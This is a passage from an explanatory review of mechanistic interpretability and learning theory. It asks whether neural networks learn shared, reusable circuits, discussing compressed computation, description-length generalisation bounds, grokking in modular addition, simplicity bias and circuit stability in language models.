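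The first results that seemed to show computation in superposition were misleading. Braun and colleagues (2025) introduced a model of "compressed computation", which had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs with 50 neurons. Its error was lower than a network could achieve by computing 50 of the functions and ignoring the rest. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025) traced this advantage to the residual stream, which mixed the inputs slightly. The targets were therefore effectively ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is an unintended mixing matrix. The network gained its advantage by fitting the Mx term, and the advantage grew with the size of M and disappeared when M was removed.

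Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and trained the network again. With the usual squared error, it learned half the functions perfectly and ignored the others. When they used the fourth power of the error instead, it learned all 100 about equally well. The results differ because missing two functions by 0.75 each gives a larger total squared error than getting one right and missing the other by 1 (1.125 versus 1), but a smaller total when the errors are raised to the fourth power (0.63 versus 1). Every exponent above 2 that they tried spread the error evenly.

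The new solution looks much like the redundant copies in the hand-built constructions. Each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 sets. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's activations onto the neurons of another, the second input's output was always the strongest, so the choice of neurons identifies the function. The network also shrinks its outputs below their correct values, which reduces leakage into the many outputs that should be zero. A simplified network with the same sets of neurons and three adjustable numbers had 1.13 times the trained network's loss, compared with about 28 times for a network that ignored half the functions.

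Another trained network reached a very different solution. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained one-layer networks to report, for each of the 4,950 pairs of 100 inputs, whether both inputs were on. A typical network had 1,000 neurons, and three inputs were on at once. Every neuron ended up contributing to every output. Each neuron's weights took one of two values, roughly 0.1 and −0.25, in no discernible pattern. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four types according to their two weights. With a bias of 0.05, and ignoring the other inputs, their outputs are:

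| Type of neuron (its two weights) | Neither input on | Only the first on | Only the second on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.1 and 0.1) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B (0.1 and −0.25) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| C (−0.25 and 0.1) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| E (−0.25 and −0.25) | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readout: 4(A + E − B − C) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the right answer. Other active inputs add noise, but the readout removes most of it by averaging over many neurons of each type. By Newgas's approximate calculation, this dense solution is more accurate than a sparse one when few inputs are on. The network learned the dense solution even when it had enough neurons to give every pair its own. A first layer with random, untrained weights led to a similar readout, so the readout may do much of the computation, rather than anything resembling separate circuits.

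The reanalysis of the 50-neuron model doesn't undermine this result, because the task and the network are different. But the two findings differ on how functions share neurons. In the 50-neuron network, a function depends on a small set of neurons that researchers can find and move, while in Newgas's network, removing any neuron slightly affects every output, so the functions can't be separated by neuron. The loss can't fully explain sharing, since Newgas used a form of squared error, although he weighted it to give the rare cases more influence.

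Both networks have only one layer of neurons, so the propagation error never arises. Dense sharing may be workable only because no later layer has to compute with the noisy results. Preliminary experiments by the researchers who developed the corrected construction are consistent with this. Their one-layer networks confined each circuit to a few neurons only after the researchers added noise to the inputs to imitate the conditions in a later layer.

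It is still unclear whether deeper networks learn such solutions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* found no guarantee in the literature that ordinary training reaches the hand-built constructions. Language models may have some of the necessary noise suppression. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites perturbation experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim that suggest feature-specific error correction. Such correction would make computation in superposition easier, but evidence for it doesn't show how many circuits a model holds.

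The number of circuits one network can hold may be fairly small. Early attempts to split GPT-2 Small's weights into simple pieces have rarely found more pieces than there are neurons in a layer. A language model could still remember many facts, because each fact doesn't need its own circuit. For example, a model could use the same neurons to produce "Paris" after both "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is".

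## Why would compression favour shared parts?

Having room for many circuits does not explain why a network would share them between tasks. Supporters of the library hypothesis usually explain sharing by compression. They argue that a model with a short description tends to generalise, and that describing a part once takes fewer bits than describing it again for every task that uses it. This argument works well for descriptions but less well for weights, because a network can have a short description without having shared parts.

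### Measuring simplicity in bits

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, written in some fixed programming language. A million alternating zeros and ones have a low K because a short program can print them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a K of about a million. Changing the language changes K by at most the length of a translator between the two languages. That length is the same for every object, but it can matter a lot when data are scarce. No algorithm can compute K in general, but compressing an object gives an upper limit on K.

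Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, uses program length to make predictions. Every program that might have produced the data gets a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is its length in bits. Each additional ten bits of length therefore cuts the starting weight by a factor of about a thousand. The method discards programs that don't match the data and combines the predictions of the rest according to their weights. If a K-bit program generates the data, the total prediction error over the whole sequence is at most about K bits, plus whatever is truly random. No computer can run every program, so the method is only a theoretical ideal.

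The two-part code of the minimum description length principle is more practical. It scores a model by

total length = L(model) + L(data given the model)

where the last term is the number of bits needed to correct the model's predictions. For example, a table of sums modulo 113 has 12,769 entries. Each answer takes log₂ 113, or 6.8 bits, so the whole list takes about 87,000 bits. A program that adds two numbers and takes the remainder might need a few hundred bits, with nothing left to correct. If 100 entries broke the rule, listing them would add about 2,000 bits, and the program with its exceptions would still be far shorter than the table.

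### From short descriptions to generalisation

Suppose we fix a code for models before seeing any data, and training then produces a model whose description takes K bits. If errors range from 0 to 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error − training error ≤ √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where n is the number of training examples and the test error is the expected error on new examples from the same source. For a single model chosen in advance, the probability that its training error is too low by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²). At most 2ᴷ models have descriptions of K bits, so the probability that any of them is this lucky is at most 2ᴷ exp(−2nε²). Setting that equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound. (The full proof covers all lengths at once, by allowing longer descriptions a smaller share of δ.) In short, there are few short descriptions, so one of them is unlikely to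 fit the data by chance.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points out that the bound counts bits rather than weights, so it can be informative even for a model with many more weights than training examples. To apply the bound, *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) recommends training a network, measuring its training error, and using the size of the stored file as K. Earlier researchers used a bound of this kind to guarantee, with at least 95% confidence, that an image classifier with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6% on a standard set of small photographs.

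Compressing the raw weights directly works badly because, according to *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024), they contain random information left over from the initial weights and from training. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi et al., 2023) restricts the weights to a space with fewer dimensions, and often obtains tighter generalization bounds for larger models. This kind of compression isn't designed to find repeated circuits, so its success isn't evidence of a library of reusable circuits.

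The bound also has limitations that matter for the library hypothesis. It assumes the examples are independent and that new ones come from the same distribution, so it gives no guarantee for combinations that never occur in training. It is also only an upper limit, so a model with a long description may still generalise well.

### What a library saves

Suppose a model performs 1,000 tasks, each task uses 3 of 50 subroutines, and each subroutine takes 10,000 bits to describe. If every task has its own copies, the description takes 1,000 × 3 × 10,000 = 30 million bits. If the tasks share a library, describing each subroutine once takes 50 × 10,000 = 500,000 bits. The description must also list the three subroutines each task uses. A pointer to one of 50 items takes log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, so the 3,000 pointers add about 17,000 bits.

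| How the model stores its subroutines | Description length | Bound with 10 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copies for each task | 30 million bits | 1.02 |
| Library with pointers | 517,000 bits | 0.13 |
| Library with pointers and routing (4,096 bits per use) | 12.8 million bits | 0.67 |

The bound of 1.02 is vacuous, since two error rates can't differ by more than 1. The model with separate copies would need about 580 million examples to bring the bound down to 0.13.

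Selecting parts from the library requires pointers, which make up only 3% of its description here. To use the right pointers, a network must also identify the task, usually from the input, and the weights of the gate that does this add to the description. Separate copies need a similar gate to pick the right copy, so identifying the task adds about the same length with or without a library.

Sharing also requires extra bits to move the operands to the shared subroutine and the answer back. Suppose each use needs two 16 × 16 matrices at 8 bits per weight, which is 4,096 bits per use, or 12.3 million bits in all. The library is still shorter than the copies, but routing removes much of its advantage. If routing needed more than about 9,800 bits per use, nearly as much as the subroutine itself, separate copies would be shorter. Compression therefore favours sharing large parts and copying small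 ones. This may be one reason why the small networks of Csordás and colleagues learned two adders instead of sharing one, although nothing in their training explicitly counted bits.

DreamCoder, which Ellis and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a system that learns to write programs. It starts with basic operations and a set of tasks, each specified by example inputs and outputs. A neural network guides the search for programs that solve the tasks. The system then rewrites the successful programs to expose repeated pieces, and adds a piece to its library if this reduces the combined length of the library and the programs. The neural network then trains on the solved tasks and on random programs built from the new library, and the cycle repeats.

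On tasks with lists of numbers, DreamCoder learned a function for the largest element, used it to build one for the nth largest, and used that to sort. A sorting program is short with these functions and very long without them, so learning them also made the program easier to find. But ordinary neural networks don't have DreamCoder's objective, which rewards short descriptions, or its programming language, in which calling a function adds little to a program's length.

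### Deep learning as a search for programs

In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Furman proposes that ordinary training does something similar anyway. Furman uses "program" to mean a computation composed of simple pieces, each of which takes only a few inputs. The architecture is like a blank programmable chip, and training configures it. Furman's direct evidence is the circuits researchers have found in trained networks, and three more general observations support the idea.

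The number of parameters needed to approximate an arbitrary smooth function to a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and a one-megapixel image has about a million inputs. Networks of practical size can still classify images, so the functions they learn must have some special structure. Compositional structure would be enough, because a network can represent any Boolean circuit of moderate size with a moderate number of neurons. Furman also notes that the functions for which deep networks need exponentially fewer parameters than shallow ones are consistently those built up step by step.

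Furman's argument about generalisation starts from an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which the same image classifier generalised well from real labels and also learned random labels almost perfectly. We would expect this from a search that prefers short programs, because real labels have a fairly short explanation, while random ones require something like a lookup table. Separately trained networks may find similar programs, since their internal representations are often similar enough for a simple linear map to convert one network's activations into another's.

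These observations are consistent with the program view, but also with other kinds of simplicity. Wilson reproduces the contrast between real and random data with a polynomial of order 150, trained with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. The polynomial fits structured data with a smooth curve and can still fit pure noise exactly. It is biased towards simple solutions but has no library of subroutines. Also, the evidence from depth concerns composition, which does not require reuse, since a network could compose parts that each serve a single task.

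Furman acknowledges two large gaps. Programs are discrete and weights are continuous, so we can move smoothly from weights that implement one program to weights that implement another, and no existing theory specifies where the program changes. It is also unclear how gradient descent, which makes small local adjustments, could find short programs when every known method of searching for them directly takes exponential time or worse. Furman speculates that programs with common structure may lie close together in the space of weights, which would let training build complicated programs from simpler ones.

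### Short descriptions without shared weights

K is a property of a function, so two networks that compute the same function have the same K. Suppose a network contains 3,000 separate subroutines, each an exact copy of one of 50 originals. We can still describe its function in 517,000 bits using the library and pointers, so the bound is still 0.13. The short description explains why the network generalises, even though none of its weights are shared.

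A network that runs its layers once can't avoid some copying. A program can compute x¹⁶ by calling one squaring function four times, each time on the previous result. In the network, the four squarings happen at successive depths, and each needs its own copy of the weights. The network's description is still short because the four blocks are the same and need to be described only once.

A supporter could reply that separate copies of a subroutine are unlikely to stay identical. If each copy learns from a different task, each will make slightly different errors, and a description of the network must specify all of them. Shared weights avoid this problem and let each subroutine learn from 60 tasks on average, instead of one. This is a good argument that sharing helps a network learn, but it depends on how the network trains, which K doesn't measure.

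A commenter on Furman's essay argued that generalisation depends only on the function, so it would be clearer to say that networks find simple functions than that they find short programs. Furman replied that gradient descent adjusts one particular implementation, and that two implementations of the same function can respond differently to further training. That is true, but it means we can't determine from K alone which implementation a network has.

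Even when compression does lead to shared weights, the shared parts need not be separable. Suppose a network must output both a² + b² and ab. It could compute a², b² and ab with three multiplications, and removing the part for ab would leave the other output intact. Or it could use only two, by computing

s = (a + b)² and d = (a − b)²

and then a² + b² = (s + d)/2 and ab = (s − d)/4. In this shorter solution, removing either part spoils both outputs. Another solution with two multiplications computes ab and (a + b)², and then subtracts 2ab from the square. It keeps a separate part for ab. The number of multiplications gives no reason to prefer the separable solution to the tangled one.

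Training may also fail to find any short solution. Suppose the right answer depends on whether an odd number of 10 particular inputs, out of 100 binary inputs, are ones. Specifying the 10 inputs takes about 44 bits, and linear algebra can identify them from little more than 100 examples. For gradient descent, according to another commenter on the essay, the work grows roughly as nᵏ for k inputs out of n, which is 10²⁰ here. The only difficulty is selecting the right inputs, so a selection with a short description can be extremely hard for gradient descent to learn. Furman also gives the example of pseudorandom functions, which have short programs, but if training could find those programs efficiently, it would break modern cryptography.

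The commenter also recalled an experiment in which a network had to combine several simple judgements about images into one odd-or-even answer. Training stalled at about four judgements when the network learned only from the final answer, but the network could handle up to 20 when each judgement had its own target. If this holds more widely, whether a network learns reusable parts may depend on having tasks that use each part on its own.

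### What the formal results prove

Bayesian learning offers one way to connect weights with description length. It treats every setting of a network's weights as a hypothesis, starts with a uniform spread over some range of settings, and gives more influence to those that predict the data well. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, proved a bound on the total error of such a learner over n examples. For any setting w and any tolerance ε,

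total error ≤ total error of w + nε + log₂(V / V(w, ε))

Errors are in bits, V is the volume of the starting range, and V(w, ε) is the volume of the settings whose predictions are within ε of w's on every possible input. The last term acts as a description length. A weight that must stay within 1/256 of its range contributes 8 bits, and a weight whose value makes no difference contributes none.

Copies do carry a penalty here, because every copy must separately have the right weights. Suppose each subroutine in the library example has 1,250 weights that need 8 bits of precision, or 10,000 bits in all, and the copied solution contains 3,000 copies. If the architecture allows both arrangements, shared solutions fill a larger volume than copied ones by a factor of about 2 to the power of 29 million, or 2 to the power of 17 million with the routing overhead in the table. (This ignores the number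 of ways to arrange each solution within the network.) A Bayesian learner would therefore overwhelmingly favour the library. Unlike K, this gives a reason to expect sharing in the weights themselves.

Bushnaq's bound also holds when new inputs come from a different distribution. However, it limits the total error of a learner that keeps updating as it sees the right answers, so it does not ensure that a network with fixed weights handles a new combination the first time. The bound also applies to Bayesian learning, while ordinary training uses gradient descent. The two can perform very differently. For example, a Bayesian learner could solve the odd-or-even problem from few examples, but gradient descent struggles with it.

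The proof also doesn't show that networks behave like programs. Its definition of a network is broad enough to include a family of polynomials. *From SLT to AIT* conjectures that learning over programs can do nearly as well as learning over any given network, but says the converse is probably false for arbitrary architectures. Bushnaq had hoped to prove the converse for transformers that write out intermediate steps, but found this harder than expected.

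Another connection comes from the size of the weights. Many training runs use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, so training does more than minimise the loss. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, a preprint, proved that for networks that compute a function of complexity K,

smallest possible Σᵢ |θᵢ/δ|ᵖ ≈ K / log₂ K

where the θᵢ are the weights, δ is the spacing between the values a weight can take, and p is at least 1. The ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K grows. If every weight is 0 or ±δ, the left side simply counts the non-zero weights, so a function with a K of one million bits needs roughly 50,000 of them. Musat also proved that, with a correctly scaled penalty on the weights, the best possible solution compresses the training data about as well as the best two-part code, again in the limit of very complex tasks.

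These results assume a transformer that applies the same block repeatedly, with memory that can keep growing and weights of fixed precision. A standard transformer runs through its layers once for each token, though a model that writes out its reasoning also works in a kind of loop. Musat expects the result to hold for most looped architectures that can run any program. A more serious limitation is that the proof is about the best possible weights rather than those gradient descent finds. The link may not extend to Bayesian learning either. When Musat considered very wide networks with independent random weights, almost all of them either had large norms or never produced any output.

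The construction in Musat's proof is also a compressed network without separable circuits. It stores a program in the positions of the non-zero entries of one weight matrix. The positions of 1,000 such entries in a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix can encode about 11,400 bits. A small circuit reads the matrix, and the rest of the network acts as a general-purpose computer that runs the program. Even if the program contains a library of subroutines, no group of weights is dedicated to any of them, and moving one non-zero entry could change much of the program. Nobody has suggested that training finds this solution, but it proves that small weights and a short program don't guarantee separable circuits.

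For networks that run their layers once, circuit size may be a better measure than program length. In *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (2025), Jacot proved upper and lower bounds that link the size of the binary circuits that approximate a function to a measure of weight size in residual networks, whose layers add to a running total as a transformer's do. A binary circuit can send one result to many later gates without extra gates to recompute it, but it needs two adders to add two pairs of numbers at once. Sharing one adder makes the circuit smaller only if it needs one sum at a time and switching between the pairs takes fewer gates than a second adder. A preference for small circuits could therefore explain why InceptionV1 shares its curve detectors while the networks of Csordás and colleagues duplicate their adders, although two cases are weak evidence.

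## Do networks that generalise hold shorter solutions?

In small experiments, networks that generalise often do hold shorter solutions. Researchers have watched a network replace memorised answers with a compact rule, and have shown that networks generalise worse when their bias towards simple functions is weaker. But this evidence concerns how simple a network's function is or how large its weights are, so it doesn't show that simpler networks reuse more of their parts.

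### From memorised answers to a rule

The clearest example is grokking, in which a network learns its training examples perfectly but generalises only much later. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported it in small transformers that learned to fill in tables of operations, such as division modulo 97. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to work out from the equations alone how the numbers were related. In the best-known run, a network trained on half of the table got almost all of its training examples right within 1,000 steps, but showed little sign of generalising before 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to get the rest of the table right.

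Not every operation led to grokking. Networks trained on x³ + xy² + y only memorised their examples, even when these made up 95% of the table. Networks did generalise on an operation that divides x by y when y is odd and subtracts y from x when y is even. These networks would be a natural place to look for a gate, since whether y is odd or even determines which operation to apply, but Power and colleagues did not trace how the networks solved the task.

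Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network learns when it groks addition modulo 113. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network they studied treats addition as rotation. It places a number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The embedding supplies the sines and cosines of these angles, and the attention heads and MLP block combine them:

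cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output weights then score each possible answer c with a sum of terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), one for each frequency w. For the right answer, every angle is a whole number of turns, so every cosine is 1. The network needs no separate step to take the remainder, because adding 113 to a number brings it back to the same point on the circle.

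This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score too close to the right one. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 is 112/113 of a turn away and scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the right one scores 5.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by ablation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output increased the loss significantly, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. They then used ablation to track the circuit through training. Removing the five frequencies should raise the loss on the training examples if the network relies on the rule, but hardly change it if the network relies on memorised answers.

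During the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised its examples. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it relied increasingly on the five frequencies, although its accuracy on new pairs was still poor. Between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, the memorised answers faded and the loss on new pairs fell sharply. The rule therefore formed gradually, and the apparently sudden improvement came later, when the network shed its memorised answers.

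### How much weight decay matters

The sum of the squared weights fell while the rule formed and dropped sharply when the memorised answers disappeared, so weight decay probably drove both changes. Nanda and colleagues found that weaker weight decay delayed grokking considerably, and that their networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation.

Power and colleagues measured how weight decay affects the number of examples a network needs to generalise. For a table of permutations of five objects, weight decay more than halved this number compared with most other changes to training. Pulling the weights towards their starting values instead of towards zero also helped, but less, so a preference for small weights explains only part of the benefit. Weight decay is not always necessary, since the network in the million-step division run generalised without it.

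The effect may occur because a rule makes better use of its weights than a table does. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, call a circuit efficient if it can produce high scores with small weights. Memorising another example requires larger weights, while a rule that already covers the example needs no change. Memorising should therefore be more efficient when there are very few examples, and the rule should be more efficient beyond some critical number. Grokking then occurs when the rule is more efficient but slower to learn.

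Varma and colleagues confirmed four new predictions of this account, including two kinds of behaviour they believed nobody had reported. When they took a network that had grokked and continued training it on far fewer examples, it went back to memorising and its accuracy on new inputs collapsed. When they trained networks on close to the critical number of examples, some generalised only partly, including one that reached 83% accuracy on new inputs. The reversal is especially good evidence, because a reversal would be surprising if training simply kept whatever rule it had found.

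The result resembles the trade-off in the two-part code, because a list of answers grows with every new example while a rule stays the same length. However, Varma and colleagues measured efficiency by the size of the weights rather than in bits, and the known links between weight size and description length don't cover ordinary training.

### Why one rule is not a library

Delayed generalisation, or grokking, is not by itself evidence of circuits. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also found it in linear regression and Gaussian processes, which have no layers of neurons to form circuits. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, traced the delay to a mismatch between how training loss and test loss depend on the size of the weights. They produced grokking on images and language, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks.

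The circuit for modular addition is better evidence, but only that a network's parts can be separate. Of the network's 512 MLP neurons, 433 closely follow a single frequency, and each frequency's group of neurons affects the output only at that frequency, so the groups are fairly separate. But they all perform the same kind of calculation with different neurons, which looks more like duplication than reuse. Every group contributes on every input, and the network adds up the results, so no gate selects among them. The network has only one task, so it can't show whether parts are reused across tasks.

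It is also unclear how often larger models go through such a change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability, says that researchers have demonstrated this way of tracking a circuit's formation most completely in the controlled setting of grokking.

### A preference that exists before training

Networks can favour simple functions even before they learn anything. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues studied functions that take seven binary inputs and give one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 output bits describes each function completely, and there are 2¹²⁸ such functions. They measured the complexity of each string with a Lempel-Ziv method, which gives repetitive strings short descriptions. For example, a function that copies its first input produces 64 zeros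 followed by 64 ones, so it counts as simple.

Mingard and colleagues set the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which functions it computed. Individual simple functions came up far more often than individual complex ones. The number of functions roughly doubles with each additional bit of complexity, but in the networks most strongly biased towards simplicity, the probability of any particular function roughly halves. The two effects nearly cancel, so these networks are about as likely to produce a function at one level of complexity as at another.

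Mingard and colleagues tested whether this preference helps networks generalise by varying its strength. In networks whose neurons use the tanh function instead of ReLU, larger random weights weaken the preference. They trained networks with strong and weak preferences on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2⁶⁴ functions fit the training data, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the other inputs. The networks with the stronger preference made far fewer errors when the target function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex.

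Even the weaker preference made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function, but this was not enough to offset the huge number of complex ones. Larger starting weights could also have affected training in other ways. However, Mingard and colleagues used the preference before training and how well each function fitted the data to accurately predict what trained networks would learn, which suggests that the preference itself was important.

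This is the strongest evidence here that simplicity helps cause generalisation, because the researchers changed the networks' preference for simple functions and saw the effect. But the evidence is only about functions, and the measure, like Kolmogorov complexity, can't distinguish shared parts from separate copies. Networks with random weights also have this preference, so it doesn't depend on training having built a library.

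### Simple shortcuts

A preference for short descriptions can also lead a network to the wrong rule. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, trained small networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was 5 or higher. The images came from two sources. In one, red meant a high digit and green a low one, and in the other the colours were reversed. Some images also had a pattern of 32 binary pixels along the right edge. This pattern identified the source and therefore what the colour meant.

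Marty and colleagues used the two-part code to predict which of these features a network would use. If a model takes L bits to describe and leaves an average of ℓ bits per example to correct, its total length for N examples is L + Nℓ. A network that behaves like an ideal compressor should switch from a simple feature 1 to a more complex but more accurate feature 2 at

N = (L₂ − L₁) / (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)

In one version of the task, 75% of the images came from the same source, so colour alone gave the right answer 75% of the time, while the digit's shape always did. Correcting the errors from relying on colour takes about 0.81 bits per example. If shape took 4,000 more bits to describe than colour, the switch from colour to shape would come at about 4,900 examples.

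To estimate L for a feature, the researchers trained networks on increasing numbers of images in which only that feature was informative. They added up the extra loss on new images before the networks had fully learned the feature, so a feature counts as simple if a network can learn it from few examples. They then trained new networks on the ordinary images and measured how much accuracy fell when they shuffled each feature between images. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched between features gradually, while the theory predicts an abrupt switch.

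In another version of the task, more data made the networks less robust. The labels were wrong for 15% of the digits, so shape alone could match at most 85% of the labels. The two sources were equally common, which made colour useless on its own. A network that memorised 100 edge patterns could determine what each colour meant and match every label. With a moderate amount of data, networks relied mainly on shape, but with more data they switched to the patterns, which would not help with images from a new source. Having more patterns to memorise delayed the switch, as the theory predicts.

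The high correlation is impressive, but L depends on how networks learn. It measures how quickly similar networks learn each feature, so the study partly uses one set of learning experiments to predict another. L also measures which clue a network uses without showing which parts of the network process it. A network could use the same circuit for many inputs and still generalise badly if that circuit detects a misleading clue.

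### Using the same circuit for variants of a task

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, tested whether language models generalise better when they use the same circuit for different versions of a task. One experiment used addition problems with two numbers of one to eight digits each, which gives 64 combinations of lengths. For each combination, Sun measured how much each of about 79,000 connections between parts of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model mattered to the answer. To compare two combinations, Sun ranked the connections by importance in each and correlated the rankings.

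Combinations with a correlation of at least 0.6 formed roughly five groups, such as those with numbers of equal length and those with a much longer first number. Within a group, the circuits shared many connections and accuracy declined smoothly as the numbers got longer. Gemma got 70% of problems right when a six-digit number came before a two-digit one, but only 47% when the order was reversed. The order should make little difference if the model used a single general procedure for addition. Gemma also did better with two seven-digit numbers (48%) than with a seven-digit number followed by a six-digit one (28%).

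At a correlation threshold of 0.4, all 64 combinations still formed a single group, so some components probably matter for every kind of addition. The results fit a few partly overlapping procedures better than a single adder, although overlap doesn't prove that the shared components have the same function each time.

A model should sometimes use different circuits for different versions of a task. Sun also tested phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on logical expressions. When an expression contains only "not" and a truth value, adding parentheses can't change the answer. Yet the model used measurably different circuits with and without them, and its performance fell by 40% when Sun added them. When an expression contains both "not" and "and", parentheses can change the answer, so different circuits are appropriate, and performance was more stable. A researcher therefore has to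 know which versions of a task need the same computation before judging whether a change of circuit is a bad sign.

In a third experiment, two larger models answered questions about sports. Asking them to reason step by step improved their accuracy and made their circuits more consistent across random subsets of the questions. But random subsets of one dataset aren't really different tasks, and Sun acknowledges that this experiment partly measures variation in the circuit estimates.

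These studies show that consistent circuits and good performance can occur together, but not that one causes the other. Poor performance could make the importance rankings less reliable. Sun argues that duplicate mechanisms require a longer description and so weaken the guarantee of generalisation, but does not measure description length. The addition experiment also compares problems within one model, whereas the library hypothesis predicts differences between models that share more parts and those that share fewer.

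### Does gradient descent merge small circuits?

One informal explanation of how training could move from narrow circuits to shared ones was proposed after the first report of grokking. Gradient descent strengthens whatever helps with the current examples. If a circuit memorises one of 4,000 examples, only that example strengthens it, and updates for the other 3,999 may damage it, whereas a circuit that handles 100 examples is strengthened by all of them. Narrow circuits form first because they are easier to form, but broader ones should last longer and gradually replace them.

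According to the proposal, this happens in stages. In modular addition, a network could replace many memorised answers with a circuit that adds the numbers, which works whenever the sum is below 113. Another circuit could subtract 113 from sums of 113 or more, and the two could later merge into a complete rule. Weight decay and random variation in the updates would help by weakening the narrow circuits. If the same process worked across tasks, a part that served several tasks would be reinforced by all of them, which would favour a library of reusable parts.

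Critics objected that grokking may be the exception to this process. In most settings, networks might well improve steadily by combining narrow circuits step by step. Modular arithmetic may offer unusually few useful steps between memorised answers and the complete rule, which would explain why the network improves so suddenly.

Another objection was that merging may require the network to get worse first. Metals provide a comparison: many small crystals may persist for ages, even though one large crystal would have lower energy, because the atoms would have to pass through higher-energy arrangements first. Similarly, there may be no smooth path from one multiplication algorithm to another. A defender replied that a large network can hold both algorithms and gradually shift from one to the other:

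output = (1 − t) × (old circuit) + t × (new circuit)

If both circuits give the right answer, the output stays right as t goes from 0 to 1. But as the critic pointed out, the network then discards the old circuit instead of merging it into the new one. The network must also have built the new circuit already, which the proposal was supposed to explain.

Participants tried to distinguish the explanations by raising the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, once grokking had begun. If the network had found the rule and only needed to strengthen it, larger updates should have made it generalise faster. They did in a quick test on modular addition, but later tests on other operations gave inconsistent results, so the experiment did little to distinguish the explanations.

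The later work by Nanda and colleagues fits the replacement account better. In their network, the rule formed alongside the memorised answers, which then faded. However, they tracked only the five frequencies in the final circuit, so they could have missed temporary circuits that covered part of the table. The small networks of Csordás and colleagues also pose a difficulty for the proposal. They learned two separate adders, even though a shared adder would have received support from both sums.

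### Measuring compression and reuse together

None of these studies measured both compressibility and reuse in the same network. Nanda and colleagues tracked the size of the weights and identified the circuit, but they trained their network on only one task. Mingard and colleagues measured simplicity, as did Marty and colleagues, but neither group looked for shared parts. Sun compared circuits but didn't measure how far the model could be compressed.

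A direct test could use the double-addition task, in which a network must output a + b and c + d. Researchers would train many networks to the same training accuracy, with different starting weights and amounts of weight decay. They would leave certain pairs of numbers out of the first sum's training examples but include them in the second's. To measure reuse, they would remove the weights that one sum needs and test how well the network still computes the other. They would then compress each network as far as possible without changing its outputs much.

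A compression method that can describe one group of neurons as a copy of another would hide duplication, so it would help to compress each network both with and without this option. Suppose an adder takes 10,000 bits. Ignoring routing, a network with two nearly identical adders would take about 20,000 bits without the option and a little over 10,000 with it. A network with one shared adder would take about 10,000 bits either way.

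If short descriptions matter, the description length that allows for copies should predict accuracy on the pairs left out of training for the first sum. If sharing itself matters, networks with one adder should do better on those pairs than networks with two, even when that length is the same. To show that sharing causes the difference, researchers would also need to force some networks to use one adder and prevent others from doing so.

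## When does training produce gates and reusable modules?

As the informal explanation of grokking suggested, a part that serves many tasks gets updates from all of them. It can therefore learn faster than separate copies, and once it does its job well, the copies have little error left to correct. But in the clearest demonstration of this effect, the researchers supplied the gates instead of having the network learn them. Networks that learn their own gates also share parts, though often in ways that make it hard to assign a part to one task.

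### The race between paths

A network with no ReLU or other nonlinear step can only compute linear functions, however many layers it has. In return, its training is simple enough to analyse exactly. *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022), by Saxe and colleagues, keeps much of this simplicity but adds gates. In a gated deep linear network, the activations of layer v are

hᵥ = gᵥ Σₖ gₖ Wₖ hₖ

where the sum runs over the connections into the layer, hₖ is the layer that connection k comes from, and Wₖ is its weight matrix. The gates gᵥ and gₖ switch the layer and its connections on or off for each input. A path is a chain of connections from input to output. Every path is linear, but different inputs open different paths, so the whole network can compute nonlinear functions. The researchers specify the gates along with the data. Their theory therefore covers what the weights learn under given gates,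 and leaves open how a network would learn the gates.

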